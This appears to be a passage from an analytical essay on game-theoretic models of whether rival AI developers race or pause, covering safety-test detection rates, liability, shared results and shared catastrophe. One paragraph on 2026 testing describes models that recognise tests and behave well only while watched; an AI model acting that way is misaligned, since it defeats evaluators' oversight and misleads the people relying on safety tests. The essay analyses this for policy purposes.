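A cost difference of just over 10 per cent is enough to end the pause. The weaker developer would follow later because of its higher cost, so the stronger one could have a longer lead and no longer wants to wait. The weaker developer foresees this and tries to move first. It gives up trying to lead only when its disadvantage is large, and the stronger developer can then choose when to move.

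Huisman and colleagues point out that, in the middle range, the weaker firm can become more valuable when its own costs rise, because it is then less of a threat and its rival moves later. Similarly, helping a developer that is far behind could start a race that its weakness had prevented.

A fall in demand can also set off a race between unequal firms. Steg describes cases in which both firms would race at moderate levels of demand, but only the firm with lower costs would want to lead at higher levels. If that firm waits for further growth, demand may instead fall back to the levels at which both would race. To avoid this, the firm may invest much earlier than it would without the threat. This danger doesn't arise in a market that grows steadily and predictably, so uncertainty can shorten a wait as well as lengthen it.

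### How rivals could settle on waiting

Fudenberg and Tirole argue that when preemption and joint waiting are both equilibria, it is reasonable to expect firms to choose the one that is better for all of them. Weeds adopts the same rule. In her model, both firms do better in every joint-waiting equilibrium than under preemption, and they do best in the one where they wait longest. In the upgrade example with x at 2.4, the developers could plan to move together at any Y from 2.00 to 3.33. Identical developers would have no reason to disagree about which Y to choose, since both do best at 3.33.

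An agreement to wait is also easier to keep than an agreement about who goes first. Huisman and colleagues explain that no firm would accept the follower's role without compensation. The leader would have no reason to pay once it had invested, even if the law allowed it to. Joint waiting needs no payment and no promise that a firm would later regret. The developers would mainly have to tell each other that they intended to wait, although even that may be legally awkward. Huisman and colleagues describe the outcome as tacit collusion, and Weeds compares it to a cartel.

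The developers would still have to trust each other. Huisman and colleagues cite a result by their co-author Thijssen that joint waiting is also "risk dominant", which roughly means it is the safer choice for a firm unsure what its rival will do. This is plausible at the point where preemption would begin, because leading and following are worth the same there, so a firm that waits and is overtaken loses nothing.

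The risk is greater later, when leading is worth more than following. As in the stag hunt, a developer should then wait only if it is confident enough that its rival will wait too. If the rival would otherwise move almost immediately, the probability that the rival waits until the agreed moment must be at least (L − F)/(J − F).

At the most tempting point, the developer needs to be about 50 per cent sure of its rival if x is 2.2, about 74 per cent sure if x is 2.4, and certain if x is at the limit of 2.60. That point comes when Y is between about 1.25 and 1.4, long before the planned joint move at 3.33. The developers would therefore need the most trust partway through the pause.

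## How safety tests change the choice between moving and waiting

The news in the upgrade example was about the market. A developer can also learn about safety by testing a system before release, releasing it and seeing what happens, or watching what happens when a rival releases a similar one. How it learns affects whether it wants to wait and whether it wants its rival to wait.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, put all three ways of learning into one model. Two developers each have a system they can release in period one, in period two or never. If a developer releases its system in period one, everyone knows by the end of the period whether that system is safe, and the developer can withdraw an unsafe one before it does more damage. If a developer waits, it tests its system during period one. The test never flags a safe system, but it may miss an unsafe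 one.

The model uses these quantities:

- p is the chance that a system is unsafe;
- H is what an unsafe system costs its developer in liability, when a safe one would earn a profit of 1 per period;
- q is the detection rate, the chance that the test exposes an unsafe system;
- w is the weight of period two relative to period one;
- k is the share of the market that an early developer keeps in period two if its rival arrives late, and is always more than half;
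- m is the chance that both systems are safe.

If c is the correlation between the two systems' risks (0 if the risks are independent and 1 if the systems share every flaw), then m = (1 − p)² + c × p(1 − p). Developers that use similar methods have a higher c and so a higher m. When both have systems on the market, they split the customers equally, and each has half the profit or liability it would have had alone.

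### The choice when tests are perfect

As an illustration, suppose that p is 0.3, H is 3, w is 1, c is 0.5 and the test catches every unsafe system. Then m is 0.595, and releasing in period one has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 in that period.

A developer that expects its rival to wait can release alone and take this loss of 0.2. Its reward comes in period two, but only if both systems turn out to be safe, because it would have had the whole market anyway if its rival's system were unsafe. If both are safe, it has a share of k instead of one half. Waiting together is therefore an equilibrium when

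w × m × (k − 1/2) ≤ pH − (1 − p)

In the example, this holds for k up to about 0.84.

If a developer expects its rival to release, releasing too brings it an expected loss of only 0.1, because the two split the loss. It also avoids arriving late and getting only 1 − k of the market. Releasing together is an equilibrium once k reaches about 0.67. The table gives a developer's payoffs for three values of k.

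| | k = 0.60 | k = 0.75 | k = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| It releases, its rival waits | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Both release | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| It waits, its rival releases | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Equilibrium | Both wait | Either | Both release |

The last column is a prisoner's dilemma and the middle one is a stag hunt. In the first column, the developers don't need to trust each other, because waiting is better whatever the rival does.

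The central test gives the same upper limit. Each developer's net gain from waiting is 0.10 (0.40 − 0.30). The first-mover gain is 0.05 when k is 0.75, so the pause passes, but it is 0.14 when k is 0.90, so the pause fails. With perfect tests, the confidence a developer needs in its rival equals the first-mover gain divided by the net gain from waiting, as in the earlier stag hunt. The confidence needed rises steeply with the early developer's advantage. A developer needs to be about 19 per cent sure that its rival will wait if k is 0.70, 49 per cent sure if k is 0.75 and 79 per cent sure if k is 0.80.

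Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect k to be high for AI. An early developer collects data from its users, may use its own systems to speed up its research, and benefits when customers find it hard to switch. But Choi and colleagues do not estimate k, so we can't tell from the model which column describes the industry.

### What makes developers rush

The developers rush more readily if their systems are alike. In the example, joint waiting would survive up to a k of 0.91 if their risks were independent, but only up to 0.79 if their systems shared every flaw. With shared flaws, a developer whose system is safe can be sure that its rival's is safe too, so it will face competition in period two and wants a head start.

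Giving more weight to the future also encourages rushing. If w is 2 instead of 1, perhaps because the early developer's lead lasts twice as long, the limit on k falls from 0.84 to 0.67. Patience often helps rivals cooperate, but it has the opposite effect here because the losses from rushing come before the gains.

Liability, by contrast, favors waiting. Raising H from 3 to about 3.3 would make waiting together an equilibrium for any k, and raising it to about 4.3 would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. Choi and colleagues suggest setting liability at the harm to society divided by one plus the ratio of consumers' benefit to the developer's profit. If consumers gained as much as the developer earned, the developer would pay for half the harm. This rule would align the developers' joint interest with society's, but each developer could still have a reason to rush. The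 rule also assumes that the developer can pay, which is doubtful for a very large catastrophe.

When k is between 0.67 and 0.84, the developers may both rush to release, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by "fear of missing out". This result depends on the assumption that a developer that releases alongside its rival has half as many customers and so half the liability. That is reasonable for a product that gives some users bad advice, but not for a model that helps one person build a weapon. If an unsafe system cost its developer the full 3 regardless of market share, releasing together would not be an equilibrium for any k, and above 0.84 one developer would release early while the other waited.

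The ability to withdraw an unsafe system matters even more. Suppose a released system had to stay on the market and did the same damage again in period two. Two developers that released together would then each expect to lose 0.2 in total. With perfect tests, each would do better to wait, whatever its rival did. In this model, developers are therefore racing to release systems whose harm is large but temporary.

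### When tests miss unsafe systems

Real tests are imperfect, which makes waiting less valuable. In the example, a developer without rivals that releases at once expects −0.2 in the first period and 0.7 in the second, when it withdraws the system if it is unsafe, for a total of 0.5. If it tests first, it expects 0.7 − 0.9 × (1 − q), where q is the probability that the test detects an unsafe system. Waiting is better only if q is above about 78 per cent. Otherwise, the developer prefers to learn by releasing, much like the planner in Gans's model who could undo adoption.

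If the developer could not withdraw the system, it would never release without testing first. It would release after a clean result if the test caught at least 22 per cent of unsafe systems, and otherwise it would not release at all. A developer with a poor test therefore has more reason to release early if harm is reversible, and to hold back if it isn't.

Two developers need better tests than a single developer does, because each tests its own system and either test may miss a flaw. The next table applies the payoff formulas of Choi and colleagues to the same example, assuming the harm is reversible.

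| Detection rate q | Each developer's net gain from waiting together | Largest k at which waiting together is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 80% | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| 70% | −0.11 | 0.51 |

The net gain disappears when q falls to about 87 per cent. Below that, both developers would do better if they released together immediately. They might still wait if k were low enough, because neither would want to bear the risks of period one alone. If q is below about 69 per cent, waiting together is not an equilibrium for any k.

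Better safety tests can create a "race to the bottom" without making any developer release sooner. Choi and colleagues use that term for cases where both developers release early even though their joint profit would be highest if neither did. They find that better tests always weaken each developer's incentive to release early, at least in the cases they analyse in most detail, where liability equals profit, the two periods have equal weight and p is above one half. But better tests also increase what the developers could gain together by waiting, so an early release by both that was not a race to the bottom under worse tests can become one.

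The worked example shows how this happens when k is 0.75:

- If q is below 87 per cent, both developers release early, and this is also what would maximise their joint profit.
- If q is between 87 and 93 per cent, both still release early, but they would now earn more by waiting together.
- If q is above 93 per cent, waiting together becomes an equilibrium, although releasing together remains one too.

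Improving a test from 80 to 90 per cent would not produce a pause, and the developers would now be throwing away useful information. Improving it from 90 to 95 per cent could produce one, if the developers trusted each other enough. This illustrates Choi and colleagues' finding that precision mostly has a non-monotonic effect, because the conflict between the rivals' private and joint interests tends to arise at intermediate detection rates. When the early developer's advantage is large enough compared with the risk, as it is in the example when k is 0.90, no test is good enough to make the developers wait, and better tests only make a race to the bottom more likely.

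For someone who wants a pause, the detection rate at which waiting becomes an equilibrium matters more than the size of the conflict, because an improvement in testing that falls short of that rate might not change anyone's behaviour. Such an improvement could still be worth having, since developers would then gain more from a rule or agreement that stopped them from rushing.

### Letting a rival go first

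A developer can also learn about its own system by watching its rival's. Suppose q is 80 per cent and the correlation is 0.5. A clean test lowers a developer's estimate that its system is unsafe from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent. If its rival released a system that proved safe, the estimate falls further, to about 3 per cent. If the rival's system proved unsafe, the estimate rises to 27 per cent despite the clean test.

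With H at 3, a release breaks even at a 25 per cent risk, so the developer would now hold its system back. If its test caught more than about 82 per cent of unsafe systems, it would still release after a clean result. The rival's experience is therefore useful mainly to a developer whose own tests are mediocre.

This creates an incentive to free-ride. Suppose the two systems share every flaw, k is only 0.55 and q is 60 per cent. A developer expects 0.06 if both wait and 0.25 if both release. If only one releases, it expects 0.19 and the developer that watches expects 0.32. Each developer would release if it were sure that its rival wouldn't, but would much rather watch its rival release.

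If the tests improve to 80 per cent, waiting together becomes worth 0.188 to each developer, slightly more than the 0.185 from releasing alone, so neither releases in period one. Their combined expected value is 0.38, but it would have been 0.50 if one had released. Choi and colleagues call this outcome "insufficient entry".

Risk-taking is too low only from the developers' point of view. If the harm to society is much larger than their liability, the public may be better off when neither takes the risk. Choi and colleagues show that this holds when the harm is large enough and period two does not count for too much more than period one.

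When developers can release at any time, free-riding can turn into a war of attrition, in which each waits, hoping another will go first. In *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022) model a case where the second mover's advantage is a lower entry cost. Two firms can enter a market whose total profit varies randomly over time. The follower can learn from the leader's mistakes, so it pays at most half as much to enter as the leader, and it then takes half the market. Both firms always prefer to follow.

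The paper's main example has a 4 per cent interest rate, 2 per cent expected growth in the market's profit and 10 per cent volatility. The leader pays 1 to enter and the follower pays 0.5. A firm without rivals would enter when the market's yearly profit reached 0.0485. Two rivals both wait until it reaches 0.097, twice as high, because a leader would immediately lose half the market.

Even then, each firm enters at random, at a rate that makes its rival indifferent between going first and waiting a little longer. At a profit of 0.097, the formula gives a rate of only 1.7 per cent a year for each firm. If profit stayed at that level, the average wait for the first entry would be 29 years. At a profit of 0.15, the rate is 7 per cent and the average wait is about seven years. As soon as one firm enters, the other follows.

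The rate balances the cost of waiting against the expected gain from the rival moving first, including when that gain is information. Suppose each month of waiting costs a developer $50 million, and seeing its rival release first would be worth $500 million. The developer is indifferent between moving and waiting if the rival has a 10 per cent chance of moving each month, since 10 per cent of $500 million is $50 million. If both developers move at that rate, the first release comes after about five months on average. Doubling the value of the information would double the average wait.

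In a war of attrition, unlike the preemption race in the upgrade example, a developer benefits when its rival moves first, so it does not need to monitor the rival or trust it to wait. This makes the joint wait stable in one respect, but it has two weaknesses as a safety measure. It ends at random, whether or not the systems are ready. And if the developers are waiting for each other instead of running tests, they learn nothing until one of them takes the risk.

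The motive to free-ride by waiting to learn from a rival's release also depends on that release being informative without giving the rival a large advantage. In Dai and colleagues' model, the leader never has the market to itself, whereas an AI developer that releases first might gain months of revenue or speed up its research. Better safety tests also weaken the free-riding motive, because they give a developer less reason to watch its rival. Choi and colleagues find that once a developer's own test is more informative than its rival's release, the rival's release makes the developer more eager to release. Improving the tests could therefore, at least at first, replace a war of attrition with a race.

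### Private and published results

The developers in Choi and colleagues' model never see each other's test results, which wastes a lot of information when their systems are alike. Suppose the systems share every flaw and the two developers' tests miss flaws independently. With private results, an unsafe system reaches the market in period two if either test misses the flaw. If the developers pool their results and both hold back whenever either test finds a flaw, an unsafe system reaches the market only if both tests miss it.

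With p at 0.3 and H at 3, private tests must catch about 88 per cent of unsafe systems for waiting to raise the developers' joint profit. If the developers pool their results, each test needs to catch only 53 per cent. Pooling also keeps the pause stable at higher values of k. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, the limit is 0.55 with private results and 0.76 with pooled results. The advantage of pooling would be smaller if the two developers used similar tests that missed the same flaws.

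But the calculation assumes that testing lasts for a fixed period. If developers can act as soon as they feel confident enough, they may use shared results to move sooner. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025) analyse this case in *Information disclosure in preemption races*. In their model, several firms consider investing in the same project, which is either good or bad. While they wait, each may discover a failure that proves the project is bad. A firm that has found nothing becomes steadily more optimistic, but is never certain. If the project is good, the first firm to invest gets the whole prize.

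If failures stay private, a firm can't tell whether rivals that haven't invested are still waiting or have found a failure and given up. Being first to invest is therefore a bad sign about the project, a problem economists call the winner's curse. It makes firms wait longer to collect more evidence of their own. If every failure becomes public, firms learn faster, but they also invest sooner because the winner's curse disappears.

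In one of Bobtcheff and colleagues' examples, two firms can invest in a project that has a 50 per cent chance of being good. Investing costs 0.7 and the prize is 1. If the project is bad, each firm finds a failure at a rate of 0.8 a year, taking the paper's unspecified unit of time to be a year. When failures are public, the firms invest after about six months if nobody has found one. When failures are private, neither invests in the first year or so, and they may wait much longer. But if the project is bad, the chance that somebody invests in it is about 43 per cent in both cases, because competition cancels the whole benefit of the extra information.

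Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that someone who worries more than the firms do about bad investments should prefer that the firms keep their results private. This is a surprising argument against transparency, but it is fairly weak when applied to AI. Keeping results private delays a harmful release without making it less likely, so it helps only to the extent that later harm is less bad or people use the time to prepare.

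The result also assumes that the loser of the race gets nothing. In a version of the model where the loser keeps part of the prize, requiring more disclosure can make the firms better off in total, but it can leave them worse off if the loser's share is small. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore recommend making the race less winner-take-all before pushing for more disclosure. AI developers would be in a better position to share results if they could all sell a successful system than if they expected only one winner.

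Even then, a developer might not want to publish first. A firm that discloses less than its rival has an advantage because it learns more from the rival's failures than the rival learns from its failures. The model therefore includes a reward for disclosure, without which neither firm publishes anything. If both developers revealed their results at the same time, neither would have the disadvantage of publishing first. A fixed testing period would stop them from using what they learned to release earlier.

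### How news ends or prolongs a wait

A reassuring test result can also end a pause. In the two-period example, developers prefer to wait in period one only while p is above 25 per cent. Suppose they start at 30 per cent and run a preliminary test that would catch only a quarter of unsafe systems. If the test finds no problem, p falls to about 24 per cent, and each developer now prefers to release immediately. A weak test can therefore end the pause before the developers have run a better one if p was already close to the threshold.

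The developers are willing to skip the better test because they can withdraw an unsafe system later. But if a mistake would be permanent, the better test could be worth waiting for.

Test results that suggest danger without proving it prolong the wait. If p rises from 30 to 35 per cent, waiting together becomes an equilibrium however large the first-mover advantage k is, assuming that the remaining tests are perfect. The direction of the first results can therefore matter more than the size of that advantage. But this works only if both developers see the results. If one privately becomes more worried, the other may still release.

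Conclusive bad news about one developer's system gives its rival two reasons to slow down. The rival becomes more doubtful about its own system, especially if the two are similar, and it no longer faces the threat of being beaten. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Krieger in which drug companies became more likely to abandon a project when a competitor using a similar technology dropped out. The companies responded to the information even though they faced less competition. AI developers could react the same way to a rival's failed safety test, but only if they found out about it.

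A fixed-length pause does not change in response to news. In a preliminary paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) argues that a compulsory delay between announcing a finished model and releasing it would make released models worse. Developers would compete to announce first, and the model would be frozen during the delay, so they would release a less developed model on the same date as before. A minimum quality standard would avoid this, because announcing early would not help a developer whose model fell below the standard.

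This is a reasonable warning about rules such as the 30-day period that Hassabis proposed, if they don't let developers fix problems found during the review. But in Qi's model, everyone already knows how quality and safety improve with development time, so the review can't reveal anything or stop a release. These assumptions rule out any value from waiting. If the review could find a flaw and lead the developer to fix or withdraw its AI model, the delay might be worth having despite the incentive to announce early.

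### How good the tests are in 2026

In the example, joint waiting required detection rates of around 70 to 95 per cent, depending on k. It is hard to say whether current safety evaluations come close to that. To measure q directly, researchers would have to test systems they knew to be unsafe in the relevant way and count how many the tests caught. They can plant flaws in models and see whether testers find them, but natural flaws may be harder to find.

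Even measuring what a model can do has become difficult. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said its estimates for the model were not robust. METR was estimating an ability rather than looking for a safety flaw, so this result does not measure q. But developers and governments rely partly on ability measurements to decide how dangerous a model could be. If the measurement might be far off, a reassuring result should change their minds less.

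Some models can also recognise when they are in a test. This is a problem if an unsafe model behaves well during the test and badly afterwards. Suppose a test catches 95 per cent of unsafe models that don't recognise it and none of those that do. If a quarter of unsafe models recognise the test, the overall detection rate is only 71 per cent. In the example, this lowers the largest k at which joint waiting remains stable from 0.77 to about 0.52. Pooling results would not help much, because a model that recognised one developer's tests might well recognise the other's.

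The lower detection rate does not necessarily justify releasing an AI model to learn whether it is safe. A model that hides its behaviour in a test may also behave well for some time after release, so the developer might find out too late to withdraw it. In that case, the formal model's assumption that one period of use reveals everything is wrong, and the case for learning by releasing is weaker than the formal model implies.

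Developers' verdicts are often less definite than the test results in these models. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased AI system Astra had reached the level of cyber capability that the company calls critical (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). In Choi and colleagues' model, a test either proves that a system is unsafe or finds nothing, so neither result matches OpenAI's statement.

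How much such a verdict should affect a pause depends on how often a safe model would receive it. If safe and unsafe models were equally likely to receive it, an initial estimate of a 30 per cent chance that the model is unsafe would not change, and waiting for the verdict would have been worthless. If 80 per cent of unsafe models and 40 per cent of safe ones received it, the estimate would rise to 46 per cent, which in the example would be a strong reason to keep waiting for a better test. But two rivals could easily disagree about which case applied, and the more optimistic one would have less reason to wait.

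## Whether a shared catastrophe restrains the race

In the safety-test example, each developer bore only the harm its own system did. But a very capable system that escaped human control could ruin the company that built it, the rival that had held back, and everyone else. This might make rivals more careful, since no developer wants to win a race that ends in its own ruin. A developer that holds back alone, though, is still exposed to whatever its rival releases.

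### Two answers that seem to conflict

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that a large enough shared danger can make restraint stable. In their model, two countries each choose once between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means doing less to reduce the risks. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, from the added danger.

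Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 per cent. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two invented values of c.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It keeps to the baseline, its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a stag hunt. Restraint is an equilibrium when c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which equals 2 here. This is the central test again, because c is what each country saves when both show restraint instead of accelerating, and 2 is how much more accelerating alone is worth than accelerating together. Here, though, the gain from restraint comes from avoiding danger, not from learning.

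Both countries accelerating is also an equilibrium, however large c is. If one country accelerates, the other bears c whatever it does, so c does not affect its choice.

Tan builds a whole theory on that last point. In Tan's model, two players can each release AGI, and the first release ends the game. AGI is worth V and costs I to release. It is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe, both players lose D. The follower gets a share S of the value if the system is safe. The payoffs are

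leading: L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

following: F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following once V exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)π]

which does not depend on D. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

which rises with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Within it, a player releases AGI at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more by following. A worse catastrophe widens this range and, according to Tan, does nothing to deter the race.

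*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

### Testing the cancellation

Tan compares leading with following, which makes sense for a player that expects its rival to release if it holds back. A player that expects its rival to wait too should compare leading with both waiting, and in that comparison the loss from a shared catastrophe does not cancel out.

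Suppose V is 6, I is 1, D is 10 and S is zero, with no discounting. If the chance of safety is 50 per cent, Tan's thresholds are 2 and 12, so V is inside the suicide region. The leader gets −3 and the follower gets −5. If the developers could instead wait until safety research had raised the chance to 90 per cent, one would then release and get 3.4 while the other got −1. If each were equally likely to be first, waiting would be worth an average of 1.2 to each developer.

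The next table shows one developer's payoffs today, assuming that each is equally likely to be first if both try to release.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **It waits** | 1.2 | −5 |
| **It releases** | −3 | −4 |

This is a stag hunt. The net gain from waiting is 5.2 and the first-mover gain is 1, so the pause easily passes the central test. Waiting is the better choice for a developer that is more than about 19 per cent sure its rival will wait.

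That figure depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe, D. The developer would need to be 83 per cent sure if D were zero, but only 8 per cent sure if D were 30. So a shared catastrophe restrains developers as long as each thinks the other might wait too.

The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. In both, the shared loss does not affect the choice of a player whose rival is going ahead anyway. Abraham and colleagues also consider a player whose rival is holding back, a case Tan's thresholds leave out, and there the loss favours restraint.

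The players in both models are states. A state would count the deaths of its own citizens as a loss, but a company's shareholders can lose no more than their investment. So a developer's D might be much smaller than the harm to society, unless its managers cared about their own survival or other people's. If D is small, the developer needs nearly as much trust as it would without any catastrophe.

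Ordinary profits can also outweigh the shared danger. In another version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, each country chooses a fixed pace and earns something from incremental progress until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, and a country that accelerates alone earns an extra 0.5 per round. In the earlier example, c would then have to exceed 6.5 instead of 2 for restraint to be an equilibrium. If AGI seems far away, a developer may care more about next year's revenue than about a disaster at the end of the race.

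### Why the wait can still unravel

The developers also have to keep waiting as their systems get safer. At a 90 per cent chance of safety, the leader's payoff is 3.4 and the follower's is −1. The follower has no chance to recover, because the first release ends the game.

If safety improves gradually, a developer is tempted to lead well before the planned date. Once the chance of safety passes 76 per cent, leading alone is worth more than the 1.2 a developer expects from keeping to the plan. Each developer then tries to move before the other, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, which pushes the date back to when the chance of safety is only 17 per cent and leading and following are both worth −8.3.

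A larger D does not change that stopping point. The prospect of catastrophe makes both developers want to wait together, but it doesn't make either of them willing to be second when the wait ends. Tan's pessimism is therefore justified when safety improves smoothly and both developers can see it coming.

Better safety prospects can therefore make a pause less stable, because developers who expect to solve the problem start racing, while fear of catastrophe can hold back those who don't. Suppose both developers believed that research could never raise the chance of safety above 65 per cent. Leading would always have a negative expected payoff, so never releasing would be an equilibrium, and each developer would get zero. The same is true for any ceiling up to 69 per cent when D is 10, and up to 89 per cent when D is 40.

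### The option that Tan does not price

Tan presents the model as an extension of real options theory and lets the value of AGI move randomly over time. But neither threshold uses the growth rate or volatility of that value. Tan acknowledges this and leaves it to future research to find the best release date and price the option to wait. The claim that the option has little value therefore comes from comparing leading with following, not from calculating what waiting is worth.

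Even Tan's benchmark for society leaves out the option to wait. Its hypothetical planner releases AGI as soon as the two players' combined expected payoff is positive, counting the harm D twice because both players would suffer it. This is like building Pindyck's factory as soon as it would make any profit.

The difference can be large. This example keeps the same values, except that the chance of disaster starts at 100 per cent and halves every year, and the last row uses an interest rate of 10 per cent.

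| When the release happens | Chance that the system is safe | Time from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Leading becomes better than following | 17% | 3 months |
| The leader's expected payoff turns positive | 69% | 20 months |
| The combined expected payoff turns positive | 81% | 29 months |
| The combined value is highest | 98% | 5.4 years |

The planner would do better to wait more than twice as long as Tan's benchmark suggests. Preemption destroys more value than Tan calculates, because it makes the developers accept a bad gamble and also deprives them of what they could still have learned by waiting.

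### When learning comes in jumps

The unravelling depends on safety improving a little every day, so that a developer can preempt its rival without accepting much more risk than if it waited. Suppose instead that the chance of safety stays at 50 per cent until one developer makes a breakthrough that raises it to 90 per cent. Nobody can predict when the breakthrough will come, and each developer is equally likely to make it first.

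Waiting together is still worth 1.2 on average, and leading before the breakthrough is still worth −3. No developer can release slightly earlier with an 89 per cent chance of safety, so waiting together until the breakthrough is now an equilibrium, although rushing is one too. Waiting remains an equilibrium as long as the chance of safety before the breakthrough is no higher than 76 per cent. With D at 30, that limit rises to 84 per cent, so in this case a worse catastrophe makes waiting more stable.

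Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, analyse a race with this kind of learning, in which two states gain knowledge of a dangerous technology in steps that come at random. At any time, each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The weaker version is less likely to win the race but also less likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely and win.

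In the model, a disaster costs each state 1 and losing the race costs e, which is less than 1 and measures the enmity between them. Consider two states that are level, when the most powerful version is too dangerous to tempt either. Neither deploys before mastering the technology if

e × (chance that an early attempt ends the race) ≤ 2 × (chance that it causes a disaster)

If both states wait, each has an even chance of losing, so the expected harm to each is e/2. An early attempt avoids this harm only if it ends the race, and it adds a risk of disaster. If losing is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster and an early attempt would end the race half the time, the states wait as long as the attempt has at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If losing is 80 per cent as bad, the chance has to be at least 20 per cent.

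The shared danger can restrain both states if neither is too averse to losing. Assuming that mastery removes all risk makes waiting more attractive, but Stafford and colleagues find broadly similar patterns without that assumption.

They also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In an example with low enmity, states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 per cent, they hold back until they are level and then use the weaker version. A safety improvement that moved the risk from just above 20 to just below 17 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would eventually make the race safer again.

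A developer that is behind can also end the pause by deploying early. When enmity is high and the weaker state's technology is good enough to win, that state takes the gamble, but it becomes more cautious if it catches up. When enmity is moderate or the weaker state has little chance of winning, it tends to hold back, and the danger rises if it catches up. So it is hard to say in general whether a close race is safer.

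Sharing the danger is not necessarily safer than leaving it with whoever takes the risk, because a state that could be harmed by its rival's mistake has an extra reason to hurry. Stafford and colleagues also study private risks, where a failed deployment harms only the state responsible. They find the same main patterns, but without that reason to hurry.

### A developer that thinks itself safer

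This reason to hurry is much stronger for a developer that considers its rival careless. Tan calls it the "saviour premium". If a developer thinks its own release would be safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂, and the follower gets no share, the advantage of leading over following is

π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂)

If a developer thinks it is safer than its rival, the shared catastrophe no longer cancels out of its decision and instead gives it a reason to go first. Suppose D is 10 and the developer thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI safely, against 50 per cent for its rival. Going first would then reduce expected harm from 5 to 4, which covers the cost of 1, so the developer would be willing to lead even if AGI had no commercial value. Both developers can reason this way at once, although they cannot both be the safer one.

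Tan cites public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as examples of this reasoning. They show how the executives justify going fast, but it's difficult to tell whether safety is the real motive, because a company racing for profit could say the same thing.

Tan concludes that the players most worried about catastrophe may race the fastest, but this again assumes that the rival will release. In the example, the developer that thinks it is safer expects −1.4 from leading, which is worse than the 1.2 it expects from waiting together. To wait, it must be at least 41 per cent sure that its rival will wait too, compared with 19 per cent when it thought the two were equally safe. If D rises to 30, the required probability falls to 25 per cent. Greater fear of a catastrophe can therefore make even this developer more willing to wait, provided it has some reason to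 expect its rival to do the same.

### When one developer's caution reduces the danger

In Tan's model, a developer that holds back does not make its rival's system safer. Abraham and colleagues make a similar assumption: both countries bear the full cost c if either accelerates, even when the careful country reaches AGI first.

The result would change if the danger depended only on the winner's method. In the earlier example, a country that kept to the baseline against an accelerating rival would still have a 25 per cent chance of winning and avoiding the danger. Restraint would then be an equilibrium when c exceeded about 2.7. Above 8, restraint would be the better choice even if the rival accelerated, so neither country would need to trust the other.

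*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds something similar in a model of two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human abilities. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. A state with a large lead may pause and still win. If losing control would be bad enough, both states pause. If it would be less bad, both may race, they may face a coordination problem, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races to catch up.

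In that model, a smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable can also help, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. But the benefit of caution depends on the leader being able to slow down and stay ahead, so it is less relevant to two developers whose systems are equally good.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite polls and expert statements, including a 2023 letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause. This is fairly weak evidence about what governments or AI companies will decide. They acknowledge in their summary, *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), that investment levels and competitive rhetoric suggest the major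 powers still expect racing to do them more good than harm.

A smaller disaster, or "warning shot", could change the developers' minds. Tan predicts that it would not stop the race, because the severity of a catastrophe, D, does not affect the choice between leading and following. Tan adds that it could speed the race up if each developer thought itself safer. But a warning shot could also lower developers' estimates of the chance that their systems are safe, which does affect the choice in Tan's formula. In the example, if that estimate fell from 50 to 15 per cent, the value needed to justify leading would rise from 2 to 6.7. AGI is worth only 6, so neither developer would want to lead.

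### Paying for the risk or sharing the prize

Tan recommends two changes to the payoffs. One is a liability that falls only on the developer that releases an unsafe system, so it doesn't cancel out. The developer would have to set the money aside before release, since nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe. The other is a guaranteed share of the prize for the follower, perhaps through a "windfall clause", an agreement to distribute very large profits from AI.

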